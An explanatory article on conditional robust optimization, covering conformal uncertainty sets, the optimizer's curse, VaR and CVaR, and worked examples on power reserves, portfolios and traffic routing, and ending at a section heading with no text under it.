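# Risk-sensitive contextual optimization and the safety case for robust decisions

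## What problem are risk-sensitive methods meant to solve?

Contextual optimization, a field of operations research and machine learning, studies how to choose an action under uncertainty when some related information is available beforehand. An electricity grid operator has tomorrow's weather forecast but does not know tomorrow's demand. A doctor has a patient's test results but does not know how the patient will respond to a drug. Both must decide before they find out. Most methods look for the action with the best average outcome. Risk-sensitive methods also consider how severe the bad outcomes could be. One such method, which three researchers in Montréal named conditional robust optimization in 2022, guards against the worst outcome in a set of plausible ones. Its developers offer it as a way to make high-stakes decisions safer.

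### Predicting first, then optimizing

Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, set out the problem in a form that fits most applications. A decision-maker observes a context x, such as the weather and the time of day. She then picks a decision z, such as a route across a city. Afterwards the outcome y comes to light (the congestion on each road), and with it the loss ℓ(y, z), which is what the decision turned out to cost. She has past pairs of contexts and outcomes to learn from. If she cares only about the average, which makes her risk-neutral in the economists' sense, she wants

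$$\min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y,z)\mid x\right],$$

the decision with the lowest expected loss given the context. She can solve this afresh for each x that comes up, and the answers together make up the best policy, that is, the best rule for turning contexts into decisions.

In practice nobody knows the distribution of y given x. The usual way round this is to train a model f that predicts the outcome from the context, and then to optimize as if the prediction were exact:

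$$\hat y = f(x), \qquad \hat z = \arg\min_{z}\ \ell(\hat y, z).$$

This is predict-then-optimize, which the review *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes as still dominant in many applications. Part of its appeal is that a firm's forecasters and planners can work separately, and that the forecasters can use any model, however opaque (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*).

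The shortcut does no harm in principle when the loss is linear in y. The expected loss of a decision then equals its loss at the expected outcome, so the optimizer needs only a good estimate of the mean. For example, the duration of a journey is the sum of the times on its roads, so a driver who cares only about the average duration can plug in the average time for each road. Average times are not enough for a driver with a plane to catch, because her loss jumps once the journey takes too long.

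### Lopsided losses: the reserve-power example

Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand of 100 MW for tomorrow and must decide how much generating capacity to hold ready. The forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their standard deviation is 5 MW on calm days, which make up 90% of all days, and 20 MW on stormy days, which make up the other 10%. The operator knows the evening before whether the day will be calm or stormy, so the kind of day is the context x. The outcome y is the demand, and the decision z is the capacity held.

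For the sake of having numbers, let each megawatt held cost 1 unit and each megawatt missing cost 20. The loss is then

$$\ell(y,z) = z + 20\,\max(0,\ y-z).$$

Predict-then-optimize sets y to 100 and holds exactly 100 MW, at a predicted cost of 100. But demand exceeds this capacity on half of all days. The shortfall averages about 2 MW over calm days and 8 MW over stormy ones, so the average cost is 140 on calm days and 260 on stormy days. The forecast is unbiased on both kinds of day. The plan goes wrong because a forecast that is 10 MW too low costs far more than one that is 10 MW too high, and because the forecast is 100 on both calm and stormy days.

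*From Data to Decisions* (2017), a paper on optimization under uncertain distributions, describes this mismatch in general terms: statisticians usually minimize a symmetric error, but a decision-maker who wants low costs is hurt more by underestimating costs than by overestimating them.

Even a risk-neutral operator facing the same prices would want more than 100 MW. She would add capacity until the chance of a shortage fell to 1 in 20, the point at which one more megawatt costs as much as it saves. That is about 108 MW on calm days and 133 MW on stormy ones, with average costs of 110 and 141. Lopsided losses alone are therefore a reason to use the whole distribution of outcomes, rather than a reason to be risk-averse. But the operator can calculate these figures only because the example specifies the size and shape of the errors. A point forecast does not include that information, a gap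 that Zhao and colleagues stress. Real forecast errors may be larger in some contexts than in others and may be skewed, and a black-box model provides no information about either.

### The optimizer's curse

The reserve problem has a single quantity to choose, but many planning problems have thousands of candidate decisions. Those problems carry a second danger, even if losses are symmetric and the estimates are unbiased.

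Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed. This happens because options that are overestimated by luck are more likely to be picked. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest illustration, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With thirty options, it would be about 2.

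The effect shrinks as the options' true values grow further apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) withdrew some of the simulation results in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader found an error. When neighbouring options differ in true value by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported, and the procedure picks the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the procedure picks the best option 98% of the time.

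For losses the argument takes one line. Write L(z) for the true expected loss of a decision, L̂(z) for an unbiased estimate of it and ẑ for the decision with the lowest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(\hat z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_z \hat L(z)\big] \ \le\ \min_z \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(z)\big] = \min_z L(z) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat z)\big].$$

The leftmost term is the loss that the optimizer reports, and the rightmost term is the loss that its choice actually incurs. The first inequality is an instance of Jensen's inequality (the average of a minimum never exceeds the minimum of the averages), and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses it to derive the same optimistic bias for decisions fitted directly to a sample of data.

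*The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and not in bad decisions. That is true in the three-option illustration, where all the options are equally good and nothing is lost by the choice. But *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026), a paper on acting on the results of experiments, holds that optimization amplifies estimation noise into biased decisions and worse performance. Both can be right, depending largely on whether some options are harder to estimate than others. Suppose one supplier offers the grid operator backup power at a known cost of 10. Ten other suppliers would actually cost 11, but the operator's estimates of their costs have errors with a standard deviation of 3. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten looks cheaper than 10, so she will almost always turn down the best offer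 for one whose cost she knows less well. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 6.4, although the true cost is 11.

Even the milder version matters for safety, because the estimate people see when they approve a plan is systematically too optimistic. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that starts from a prior belief about how good such options usually are and pulls each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. This requires a prior that someone is willing to defend. Robust optimization doesn't need a prior, but it needs something else in its place.

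### Measuring a bad outcome

To compare the risk of two decisions, a decision-maker needs a measure of how bad the bad cases are. Two measures are common in the literature. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss level that is exceeded with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst α share of cases.

Suppose decision A has ten equally likely losses: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 and 100. With α at 20%, the worst share consists of the last two. The VaR is 8, the smallest number that only two of the ten losses exceed. The CVaR is 60, the average of 20 and 100. For comparison, decision B has losses of 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20.

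| | Average loss | VaR, α = 20% | CVaR, α = 20% | VaR, α = 10% | CVaR, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | 15.6 | 8 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Decision B | 16.0 | 18 | 19.5 | 19 | 20 |

A is slightly better than B on average loss and much better on VaR at 20%, but B is better on CVaR. VaR measures only where the bad tail begins, so if the loss of 100 became 1,000, A's VaR at 20% would still be 8, while its CVaR would rise from 60 to 510. VaR also depends heavily on the chosen cutoff, and at 10% B is slightly better.

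Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made CVaR practical to use. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

$$t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ \ell - t)\right],$$

and a computer can minimize this over t and the decision together, which yields the VaR along the way. For decision A with t = 8 the formula gives 8 + 5 × 10.4 = 60, as it should. The CVaR of a loss is never below its VaR, so a decision with a low CVaR has a low VaR as well, while the reverse fails, as A demonstrates. (Readers who go to the sources should watch the notation. Many of them, *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based value-at-risk* among them, write α for the confidence level, which would be 80% here, and not for the tolerated 20%.)

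### Optimizing against a set

Computing VaR or CVaR takes a probability distribution, and the distribution is what the decision-maker lacks. Robust optimization asks her for less. She specifies an uncertainty set U(x), the outcomes against which she wants protection in context x, and then solves

$$\min_{z}\ \max_{y\in U(x)}\ \ell(y,z).$$

For each candidate decision z, she finds the outcome in the set that would make z cost the most, then chooses the decision whose worst cost is smallest. That smallest worst cost is the risk certificate r(x), which she can state in advance.

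In the reserve-power example, a natural choice for U(x) is the interval that contains demand on 90% of days of each kind, which is 92 to 108 MW on calm days and 67 to 133 MW on stormy days. The worst demand in the interval is its upper end, whatever capacity the operator holds. On a calm day, each extra megawatt up to 108 costs 1 and reduces the worst-case shortage cost by 20. Beyond 108, an extra megawatt still costs 1 but brings no reduction. The robust decision is therefore to hold about 108 MW on calm days and 133 MW on stormy ones. Demand falls outside the interval on 10% of days, but on half of those days it is below the interval and there is no shortage. Capacity therefore falls short on 5% of days of each kind, compared with 50% under predict-then-optimize.

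Some theory supports replacing a distribution with a set. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, compares two decision-makers who both know how the uncertain quantity is distributed. The risk-neutral one needs the full distribution given what she has observed. The one who judges decisions by VaR loses nothing by keeping only a set and planning for the worst case in it, provided it is the right set, but finding that set requires knowing the distribution. Any set that contains the outcome often enough still gives her a valid bound, though not necessarily the lowest.

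The set also matters for the optimizer's curse. If the outcome falls inside U(x), the worst-case figure is a true upper bound for every candidate decision at once, including the one the optimizer picks, so choosing the decision with the lowest bound cannot make that bound false. The main difficulty is then how to build the set.

### From one fixed set to a set for each context

Chenreddy's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Conditional Robust Optimization for Data-driven Decision-Making*, traces the field's development from stochastic to robust optimization. Stochastic optimization assumes a probability distribution and minimizes the expected loss, which works well when the distribution is right but can fail badly when it is estimated from scarce, noisy or outdated data. Robust optimization replaces the distribution with a set of possible values and minimizes the worst-case loss over that set. It was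 motivated partly by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2000 result that small changes in a problem's data can make an optimal solution violate the problem's constraints. With sets of a convenient shape, such as ellipsoids, and a suitable loss, the min-max problem reduces to a standard form that existing software can solve, and the method spread through engineering, finance and logistics.

Classical robust optimization, however, typically uses the same fixed set for every occasion. A grid operator who wants to be safe in storms would then have to prepare for 133 MW every day, even though the standard for calm days, which are nine out of ten, is about 25 MW lower. Contextual optimization methods could already adapt decisions to the situation, but mostly for decision-makers who care about averages.

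Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage combined the two lines of research in *Data-Driven Conditional Robust Optimization* (NeurIPS 2022). They let the set depend on the context and called this conditional robust optimization. Their method uses a neural network to sort past contexts into clusters, then builds a separate set for each cluster and adjusts its size until it contains the desired share of that cluster's outcomes. (The calm and stormy days of the example are in effect two such clusters.) On US stock data, they found that this could lower a portfolio's risk by up to 15% compared with fixed sets when the context was highly informative about future returns. They presented the work as the first to apply robust optimization to contextual optimization. That priority is uncertain, because a later paper from the same group lists a 2021 method by Ohmori among earlier approaches of this type. Ohmori's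 method builds an ellipsoid around the outcomes of the most similar past cases. Much of the work since 2022 sets the size of the set by conformal calibration, which uses a model's errors on data held out from its training.

### The safety claim

In *End-to-end Conditional Robust Optimization*, Chenreddy and Delage (2024) combine the measurement of uncertainty with robust optimization "in order to promote safety and reliability in high stake applications". They reason that decision makers in such settings tend to be risk-averse and want protection against a range of plausible futures, and that a set containing the true outcome with high probability provides that protection.

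In the reserve-power example, shortages become ten times rarer, and the average cost per day drops from 152 to 113 at the assumed prices. But the example assumes that the operator can tell calm days from stormy ones and has a properly sized interval for each, which a real operator would have to establish. If the 90% coverage holds only as an average over all days, calm days may be covered more than 90% of the time and stormy days far less. Chenreddy and Delage write that conformal theory cannot guarantee coverage in every context separately. They try to get close to it in training and report good results. Even with 90% coverage in every context, demand still leaves the interval on one day in ten. A bound that holds with 90% probability is a VaR-type guarantee, so it does not limit the loss on those days.

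The min-max rule ignores how likely the outcomes inside the set are. In the example, it recommends 108 MW whether a missing megawatt costs 20 units or 2, although a risk-neutral operator would choose 100 MW at the lower cost. The standard deviations of 5 and 20 MW describe past days, so an unusual summer or a large new factory on the grid could make them wrong, and the method would not detect the error. The word "promote" is also a claim about practice. Chenreddy and Delage tested their method on synthetic data and historical US stock prices. Those tests can show that it controls a measured risk better than its rivals do, but they did not involve decisions that affected patients or a power grid.

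## How is a prediction turned into a robust decision?

A real grid operator has only a forecasting model and a record of past days, and must build the uncertainty set U(x) from those. Most recent methods do this in five steps:

1. Fit a predictor f to one part of the record.
2. Choose a score that measures how far an outcome lies from its forecast.
3. Compute the score on held-out days, which played no part in fitting the predictor, and find a threshold that most of these scores stay under.
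4. Put into U(x) every outcome whose score in context x is at or below the threshold.
5. Find the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over U(x).

As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the forecast determines the set's centre, the score its shape and the threshold its size.

### Choosing a score

For a single quantity such as demand, the simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, which gives a set of the same width every day. In the reserve-power example, a set extending about 10 MW on either side of the forecast would cover 90% of all days, but only 39% of stormy days compared with 96% of calm ones.

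The operator can avoid this by dividing the error by an estimate h(x) of how large errors usually are in that context:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{|y-f(x)|}{h(x)}.$$

If h(x) is 5 MW on calm days and 20 MW on stormy ones, a threshold of about 1.64 covers 90% of calm days and 90% of stormy days. The sets are then the intervals from the first section, 92 to 108 MW and 67 to 133 MW. But h is a second model that has to be fitted, and Zhao and colleagues found in their numerical studies that scaling can do more harm than good when h is noisy.

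A score can also treat the two directions of error differently. The operator worries only about demand above the forecast, so she could drop the absolute value and use (y − f(x))/h(x). The 90% set then has no lower limit, and its upper limit is about 106 MW on calm days and 126 MW on stormy ones. She holds less capacity at the same coverage, but every day outside the set is now a day of shortage, instead of only half of them.

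### Calibrating on held-out data

The standard way to set the threshold is split conformal calibration. The operator computes the scores of n held-out days, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes as her threshold q the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The uncertainty set is

$$U(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}.$$

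With 99 held-out days and a miscoverage rate α of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.

If k is larger than n, no held-out score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and U(x) must contain every possible outcome. Coverage of 90% therefore requires at least 9 held-out cases, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999. An operator who wants protection against very rare events needs many held-out cases, however good her forecasting model is.

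The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose the 99 held-out days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Then the new day's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, with ties broken at random. The new outcome falls inside U(x) if its score is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score. This happens whenever the new score is among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has probability 90/100.

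For any n, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. The formula uses n + 1 because the ranking includes the new day. With 100 held-out days, the 90th score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st, which gives 90.1%. If no two scores are equal, the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). *Predict-then-Calibrate* (Sun, Liu and Li, 2023) states both this bound and the lower one.

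This argument assumes nothing about the quality of the forecasts or the distribution of the errors. A poor model has high scores on the held-out days, so its sets are wide, but they still cover 90% of outcomes. The argument does require the predictor and the score to be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out days. If the operator tries several scores and keeps the one with the narrowest sets on those days, the held-out scores are low partly by luck. The selection did not use the new day, so that day's score will tend to rank higher than the argument assumes.

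Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card limits what can come next. A steady trend in daily data breaks exchangeability because the latest day differs systematically from earlier ones.

The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from her own 99 days may be somewhat too low or too high. If the days are independent and the scores continuous, her actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. Zhao and colleagues note that the likely shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many days would reduce it to about a tenth.

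### What shape should the set have?

When the outcome has many components, such as the travel times on all the roads of a city, very different sets can have the same coverage. Ideally, the optimizer would search through all sets that contain the outcome with 90% probability for the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Sun and colleagues point out that this search is generally NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves large cases in reasonable time. The usual solution is to fix a family of shapes in advance, which requires a compromise between how closely the shape fits the errors and how easily a computer can find the worst outcome in it.

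| Shape | Score | Fit to the errors | Worst case of a linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Largest scaled error among the components | Ignores correlation between components | Very easy: a linear program |
| Ellipsoid | Distance from the forecast, adjusted for variances and correlations | Follows linear correlation, but has a single centre and is symmetric around it | Easy: a second-order cone program |
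| Polyhedron | Largest of several weighted sums of the errors | Can be lopsided, and more faces allow a closer fit | Easy: a linear program |
| Union of balls | Distance to the nearest of several predicted outcomes | Can follow separate clusters and curved shapes | Moderate: one problem for each ball |

(Linear programs and second-order cone programs are standard types of optimization problem that commercial and free software can solve at large scale.)

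An uncertainty set that is a union of several pieces is usually still manageable. The worst case over the union is the largest of the worst cases over its pieces, and *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (2017) notes that the number of constraints typically grows only in proportion to the number of pieces.

The last column of the table would look worse for some other losses. If the loss curves upwards in y, as the operator's shortage costs do, the worst outcome in a polyhedron lies at one of its corners. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, note that for K faces in d dimensions the number of corners can grow like K to the power of d/2 (rounded down). With 20 faces and 10 dimensions, that is on the order of three million corners.

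### Solving the worst-case problem

For a linear loss and an ellipsoid, the worst case has a short formula. Write ŷ for the forecast f(x) and let the loss be zᵀy, the sum of each component of the outcome times the corresponding component of the decision. The set is

$$U(x) = \{\,y : (y-\hat y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\hat y) \le q^2\,\},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. It has the variance of each component on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

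Every outcome in this set can be written as y = ŷ + Σ^{1/2}u, where u is a vector of length at most q and Σ^{1/2} is the symmetric square root of Σ. The loss becomes

$$z^\top y = z^\top \hat y + (\Sigma^{1/2}z)^\top u.$$

The first term doesn't depend on u. The second is largest when u points in the same direction as Σ^{1/2}z and has the full length q (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). It then equals q times the length of Σ^{1/2}z, which gives

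$$\max_{y\in U(x)} z^\top y = z^\top\hat y + q\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma z}.$$

The worst-case loss is the predicted loss plus a penalty for uncertainty. An optimizer can minimize this expression directly, without searching through outcomes. Specialists call the new problem the robust counterpart of the original. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) gives the same form for route planning and reports that standard solvers can solve it with little computation, even though each road must be either on the route or off it.

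The matrix under the root is Σ, although the definition of the set contains Σ⁻¹. With Σ⁻¹ under the root, the surcharge would be smaller for riskier components.

For example, an investor divides her money between two assets. The forecast is a gain of 8% for asset A and 6% for asset B. The forecast errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 percentage points, so Σ has 16 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In this example, q is 2.

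| Portfolio | Predicted gain | Surcharge | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | 8% | 2 × √16 = 8 | 0% |
| All in B | 6% | 2 × √9 = 6 | 0% |
| Half in each | 7% | 2 × √(4 + 2.25) = 5 | 2% |

Predict-then-optimize would put everything in A. The robust solution is close to an even split, with 46% in A and a worst-case gain of 2.02%. Splitting helps because the ellipsoid excludes outcomes in which both assets do as badly as possible at once. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the assets would tend to do badly together, and the worst-case gain of the even split would fall to 0.9%.

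A box gives a different answer. Suppose it allows each asset an error of two standard deviations, 8 points for A and 6 for B. For every portfolio, the worst outcome is then that both assets fall to their lower limits and return zero. The worst-case gain is always 0%, so the box gives the investor no reason to diversify.

This box contains the whole ellipse and has higher coverage, so the comparison isn't quite fair. If the errors are normal and both sets have exactly 90% coverage, the even split has a worst-case gain of 1.6% with the ellipse and 0.2% with the box.

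### Where the methods came from

Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage's 2022 method, introduced in the first section, sorts contexts into clusters and builds one set per cluster. These sets are more flexible than any in the table. For each cluster, a neural network maps the outcomes into a new space where they lie close together, and the method draws an ellipsoid around them there. In the original space, this ellipsoid can correspond to a nonconvex region (one with dents or gaps). Finding the worst outcome in that region, even for a linear loss, requires solving a mixed-integer program, a much harder type of problem because some of its variables can take only whole values.

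Chenreddy and colleagues size each set on the same data they used to train the networks, instead of using conformal calibration. They also offer a version based on resampling, but its guarantee is approximate and holds only for large samples. The rank argument does not support sets sized this way.

Tests of the method used random selections of 15 US stocks, with trading volumes and market indices as the context. Each run trained on several years of data and measured the portfolio's VaR over the following year. The largest improvement was in 2019, when the VaR at the 99% confidence level was 2.02%, compared with 2.35% for a similar neural-network method that ignores the context and 2.52% for a plain ellipsoid.

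In 2017, the method did little better overall, and at the 90% level it did worse than the ellipsoid (0.55% against 0.49%). On the 20% of days that fell in the smaller of the two clusters, its VaR at the 99% level was 1.43%, against 1.13% for the ellipsoid. Chenreddy and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of data in the small cluster, a problem for any method that splits its data to adapt to the context.

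Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, had already connected conformal prediction to robust optimization. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an outcome lies from its forecast after adjusting for the variances and correlations of the errors. The resulting sets are ellipsoids, so the formula above applies, and they have guaranteed coverage for a finite sample. Johnstone and Cox use full conformal prediction, which adds each candidate outcome to the data in turn, recomputes the scores and keeps the candidate if its score isn't unusually high. This method holds no data back, but it generally takes much more computation than a single split. They compared their sets with traditional ellipsoids on simulated problems only.

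Sun and colleagues' method is the closest to the five steps above. They take any trained predictor and split the remaining data into two parts. They use the first part to model how large the predictor's errors are in each context, and the second to find the smallest scaling factor that gives the resulting sets the desired coverage. They do this for both boxes and ellipsoids.

The second step uses the second part of the data to correct mistakes made with the first. Suppose the outcome has ten components with independent normal errors, and the first step finds a correct 90% interval for each. All ten components fall inside their intervals only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The second step would stretch every interval by a factor of about 1.56, which raises the joint coverage to 90%. The ellipsoid version fits a normal distribution to the errors, but its guarantee does not require them to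 be normal, because the stretching makes up for a poor fit.

### Sets from generative models

Boxes and ellipsoids fit badly when the plausible outcomes form separate clusters. For example, rain may cross the east or the west of a city, and a single ellipsoid that covers both possibilities also covers many unlikely outcomes. In *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023) instead use a generative model to draw K random outcomes that are plausible in the current context. An outcome's score is its distance to the nearest of these, so U(x) is a union of K balls centered on them, all with the radius q set by conformal calibration.

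Using more balls usually reduces the total volume but requires more computation, because the optimizer has to find the worst case in each ball at every step. Patel and colleagues increase the number of balls, K, until adding another hardly changes the estimated volume. They choose K on a separate part of the data so that the choice doesn't invalidate the calibration. In most of their benchmark problems, about ten balls were enough.

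Those benchmarks were knapsack problems, in which the optimizer fills a limited budget with items of uncertain value. On all six, every method tested had coverage close to the 95% target, but the methods guaranteed different values. When the item values came from an epidemic model, the union of balls guaranteed an average value of 0.38 and Sun and colleagues' sets guaranteed 0.22. An optimizer given the true values would have reached 0.52. When the distribution was roughly elliptical, the union of balls had little or no advantage over Sun and colleagues' ellipsoids.

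Their larger experiment routed traffic through Manhattan, on a road network with 4,584 junctions and 9,867 segments. A generative weather model used recent radar readings to produce possible rainfall maps for a later time. Patel and colleagues combined the rainfall with the speed limits to calculate a travel cost for each segment. The decision was how to divide traffic among the possible routes between two randomly chosen points, and the loss was the total travel cost. They compared their sets with Sun and colleagues' boxes and ellipsoids, and with a fixed box and a fixed ellipsoid that ignore the weather.

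| Set | Adapts to the weather | Coverage (128 test cases) | Average worst-case cost (10 test cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of balls | Yes | 94% | 4,171 |
| Fixed ellipsoid | No | 94% | 7,039 |
| Fixed box | No | 94% | 7,863 |
| Sun and colleagues' ellipsoid | Yes | 92% | 8,808 |
| Sun and colleagues' box | Yes | 93% | 34,559 |

The union of balls had a worst-case cost 41% lower than the next best set, at similar coverage. It also spread the traffic over several routes, while the fixed box sent all of it along one. With the box, the optimizer sets every road to its worst cost and finds the path with the lowest total, so splitting the traffic has no benefit, just as diversifying had none for the investor.

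The costs in the table are the upper bounds each method could guarantee, so they do not show that drivers would have arrived sooner. They are averages over only ten cases, and the travel costs were calculated from a formula rather than observed traffic.

Adapting to the context did not help by itself either, since both of Sun and colleagues' adaptive sets did worse than their fixed counterparts. Patel and colleagues attribute the gap between their own sets and the others to the large number of roads and the complicated distribution of costs. The adaptive box may have done very poorly because a single stretching factor has to bring all 9,867 segments inside their intervals at once, so a few segments with badly underestimated errors would widen the intervals for all the others.

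For a linear loss such as total travel cost, the nonconvexity that Patel and colleagues present as the main advantage of their regions makes no difference. A linear function has the same largest value over a union of balls as over the smallest convex set containing them. The improvement must come from the set's outer boundary, which follows the plausible outcomes more closely than a box or an ellipsoid does, and a convex set with a well-chosen boundary could do just as well.

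### Polyhedra shaped for the decision

Chen and colleagues build convex sets of this kind. Their set is a polyhedron with K faces, and its score is the largest of K weighted sums of the forecast errors:

$$s(x,y) = \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \big\{ w_k^\top (y-f(x)) + b_k \big\}.$$

Each vector w_k sets the direction of one face, and b_k shifts that face inwards or outwards. The outcomes with a score of at most q are those that satisfy K linear inequalities. For a linear loss, the duality theorem of linear programming turns the search for the worst outcome into a minimization:

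$$\max_{y\in U(x)} z^\top y = z^\top f(x) + \min_{\lambda\ge 0,\ W^\top\lambda = z}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k (q-b_k),$$

where W is the matrix with the vectors w_k as its rows. As with the ellipsoid, the result is the predicted loss plus a surcharge. The optimizer can choose z and λ together in one linear program.

The method chooses the faces in a new way. It searches for the directions and shifts that minimize the average worst-case loss, while conformal calibration keeps adjusting the size of the set. This is a form of end-to-end training, in which the quality of the decisions determines the shape of the set.

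The method has used these data to pick the faces, so the rank argument no longer applies to the data. Chen and colleagues therefore recalibrate by keeping the faces and computing a new threshold q on fresh data, which restores the guarantee. Leaving out this step made little difference on real data, where coverage was 89.4% instead of 90.0%. In one of their simulations with four-dimensional outcomes, coverage fell below the target without recalibration.

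The real data described the heating and cooling needs of buildings with different designs. The task was to divide a fixed budget between controlling heating and controlling cooling. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 80 random splits of the data, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the results for some of the methods. Regret is how much worse a decision turned out than the best decision in hindsight.

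| Set | Coverage | Area of the set | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned polyhedron, recalibrated | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |
| Union of balls | 90.6% | 0.44 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Conformal ball | 90.5% | 0.88 | 0.339 | 0.076 |
| Conformal box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Polyhedron with faces chosen for small area | 90.6% | 0.77 | 0.409 | 0.071 |

The learned polyhedron had the lowest worst-case cost of all the methods with a coverage guarantee, including several that the table leaves out. The closest of those reached 0.266. The gap is small compared with the variation between data splits, which had a standard deviation of about 0.11.

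The learned polyhedron was also more than twice as large as the union of balls. A set can extend far in directions that hardly affect the cost and still have a low worst-case cost. Making sets as small as possible, a common goal in statistics, can therefore be the wrong aim for decisions. In simulations, the learned polyhedron again had the lowest worst-case cost for a linear loss (0.054, against 0.074 for the union of balls). The two tied on an inventory problem.

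Finding the faces took about 14 minutes per run on the building data, including attempts at an exact solution that often hit a 30-minute limit. The simpler sets took a fraction of a second. A faster approximate method gave worst-case costs less than 10% higher than the exact solution, and with 600 data points it took about 2 seconds, compared with more than 5 minutes for the exact method. But the main experiments had only two uncertain quantities, so they don't show that the method would work for a network with thousands of roads.

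In the building experiment, the plain conformal box had one of the highest worst-case costs but the lowest regret, meaning its decisions were closest to the best ones in hindsight. The learned polyhedron gave a better worst-case guarantee than the box.

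## What does the guarantee promise, and why call it safety?

The risk certificate r(x) is a number that the decision-maker can read before she acts. The safety argument for conditional robust optimization rests on the claim that the actual loss will rarely exceed it. This follows from coverage in two lines. Write z(x) for the robust decision in context x. Then

$$y\in U(x)\ \Longrightarrow\ \ell(y,z(x))\ \le\ \max_{y'\in U(x)}\ell(y',z(x)) = r(x),$$

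$$P\big(\ell(y,z(x))\le r(x)\big)\ \ge\ P\big(y\in U(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

No outcome in the set can cause a larger loss than the worst one, so the certificate holds whenever the actual outcome falls in the set. The probability that the certificate holds is therefore at least the probability that the set contains the outcome.

In the reserve-power example with 90% intervals, the certificate is 108 on calm days and 133 on stormy ones, and the cost is at or below that day's certificate on 95% of days.

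Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, give the same proof for confidence sets, which statisticians put around unknown parameters, and point out that it works for any decision. A hospital could keep its own treatment protocol, compute the protocol's worst loss over U(x), and have a valid certificate. The min-max rule finds the decision with the lowest certified loss. The guarantee therefore still holds if the solver stops before it reaches the best decision, but not if it misses the worst outcome, because the r(x) it reports is then too low.

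### What the proof requires

The proof needs only coverage, which conformal calibration provides without a correct model, a known distribution or a large sample. Supporters of the guarantee find it attractive for high-stakes use because modern predictors are often too complicated to verify, and the proof doesn't depend on verifying them.

The guarantee requires that the held-out cases and the new one be exchangeable and that the loss be stated correctly. Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs 1.2 units, but the operator has entered 1. On a calm day she holds 108 MW and expects to pay at most 108 units, but she pays at least 129.6. The certificate therefore fails every calm day, even though her sets still cover 90% of outcomes.

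Writing the loss as ℓ(y, z) also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the outcome. This is reasonable for electricity demand, but less so for a patient whose recovery depends on the drug she receives. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) handles such cases by building a separate prediction set for each possible action.

A certificate is most useful to someone who can say no. Andrews and Chen consider a decision-maker who receives a recommended action with a certificate and can fall back on a safe default of known cost C, where all losses lie between 0 and 1. She accepts the recommendation only if its certificate is at most C. Her loss can then exceed C only if the certificate fails, which happens with probability at most α, and even then it cannot exceed 1. Her expected loss is therefore at most

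$$C+\alpha(1-C).$$

If the default's expected loss is 0.3 and α is 10%, this bound is 0.37. The decision maker can try the recommendations of an analyst whose model she doesn't understand, and her expected loss will be at most 0.07 higher than the default's.

### Does acting on a set waste information?

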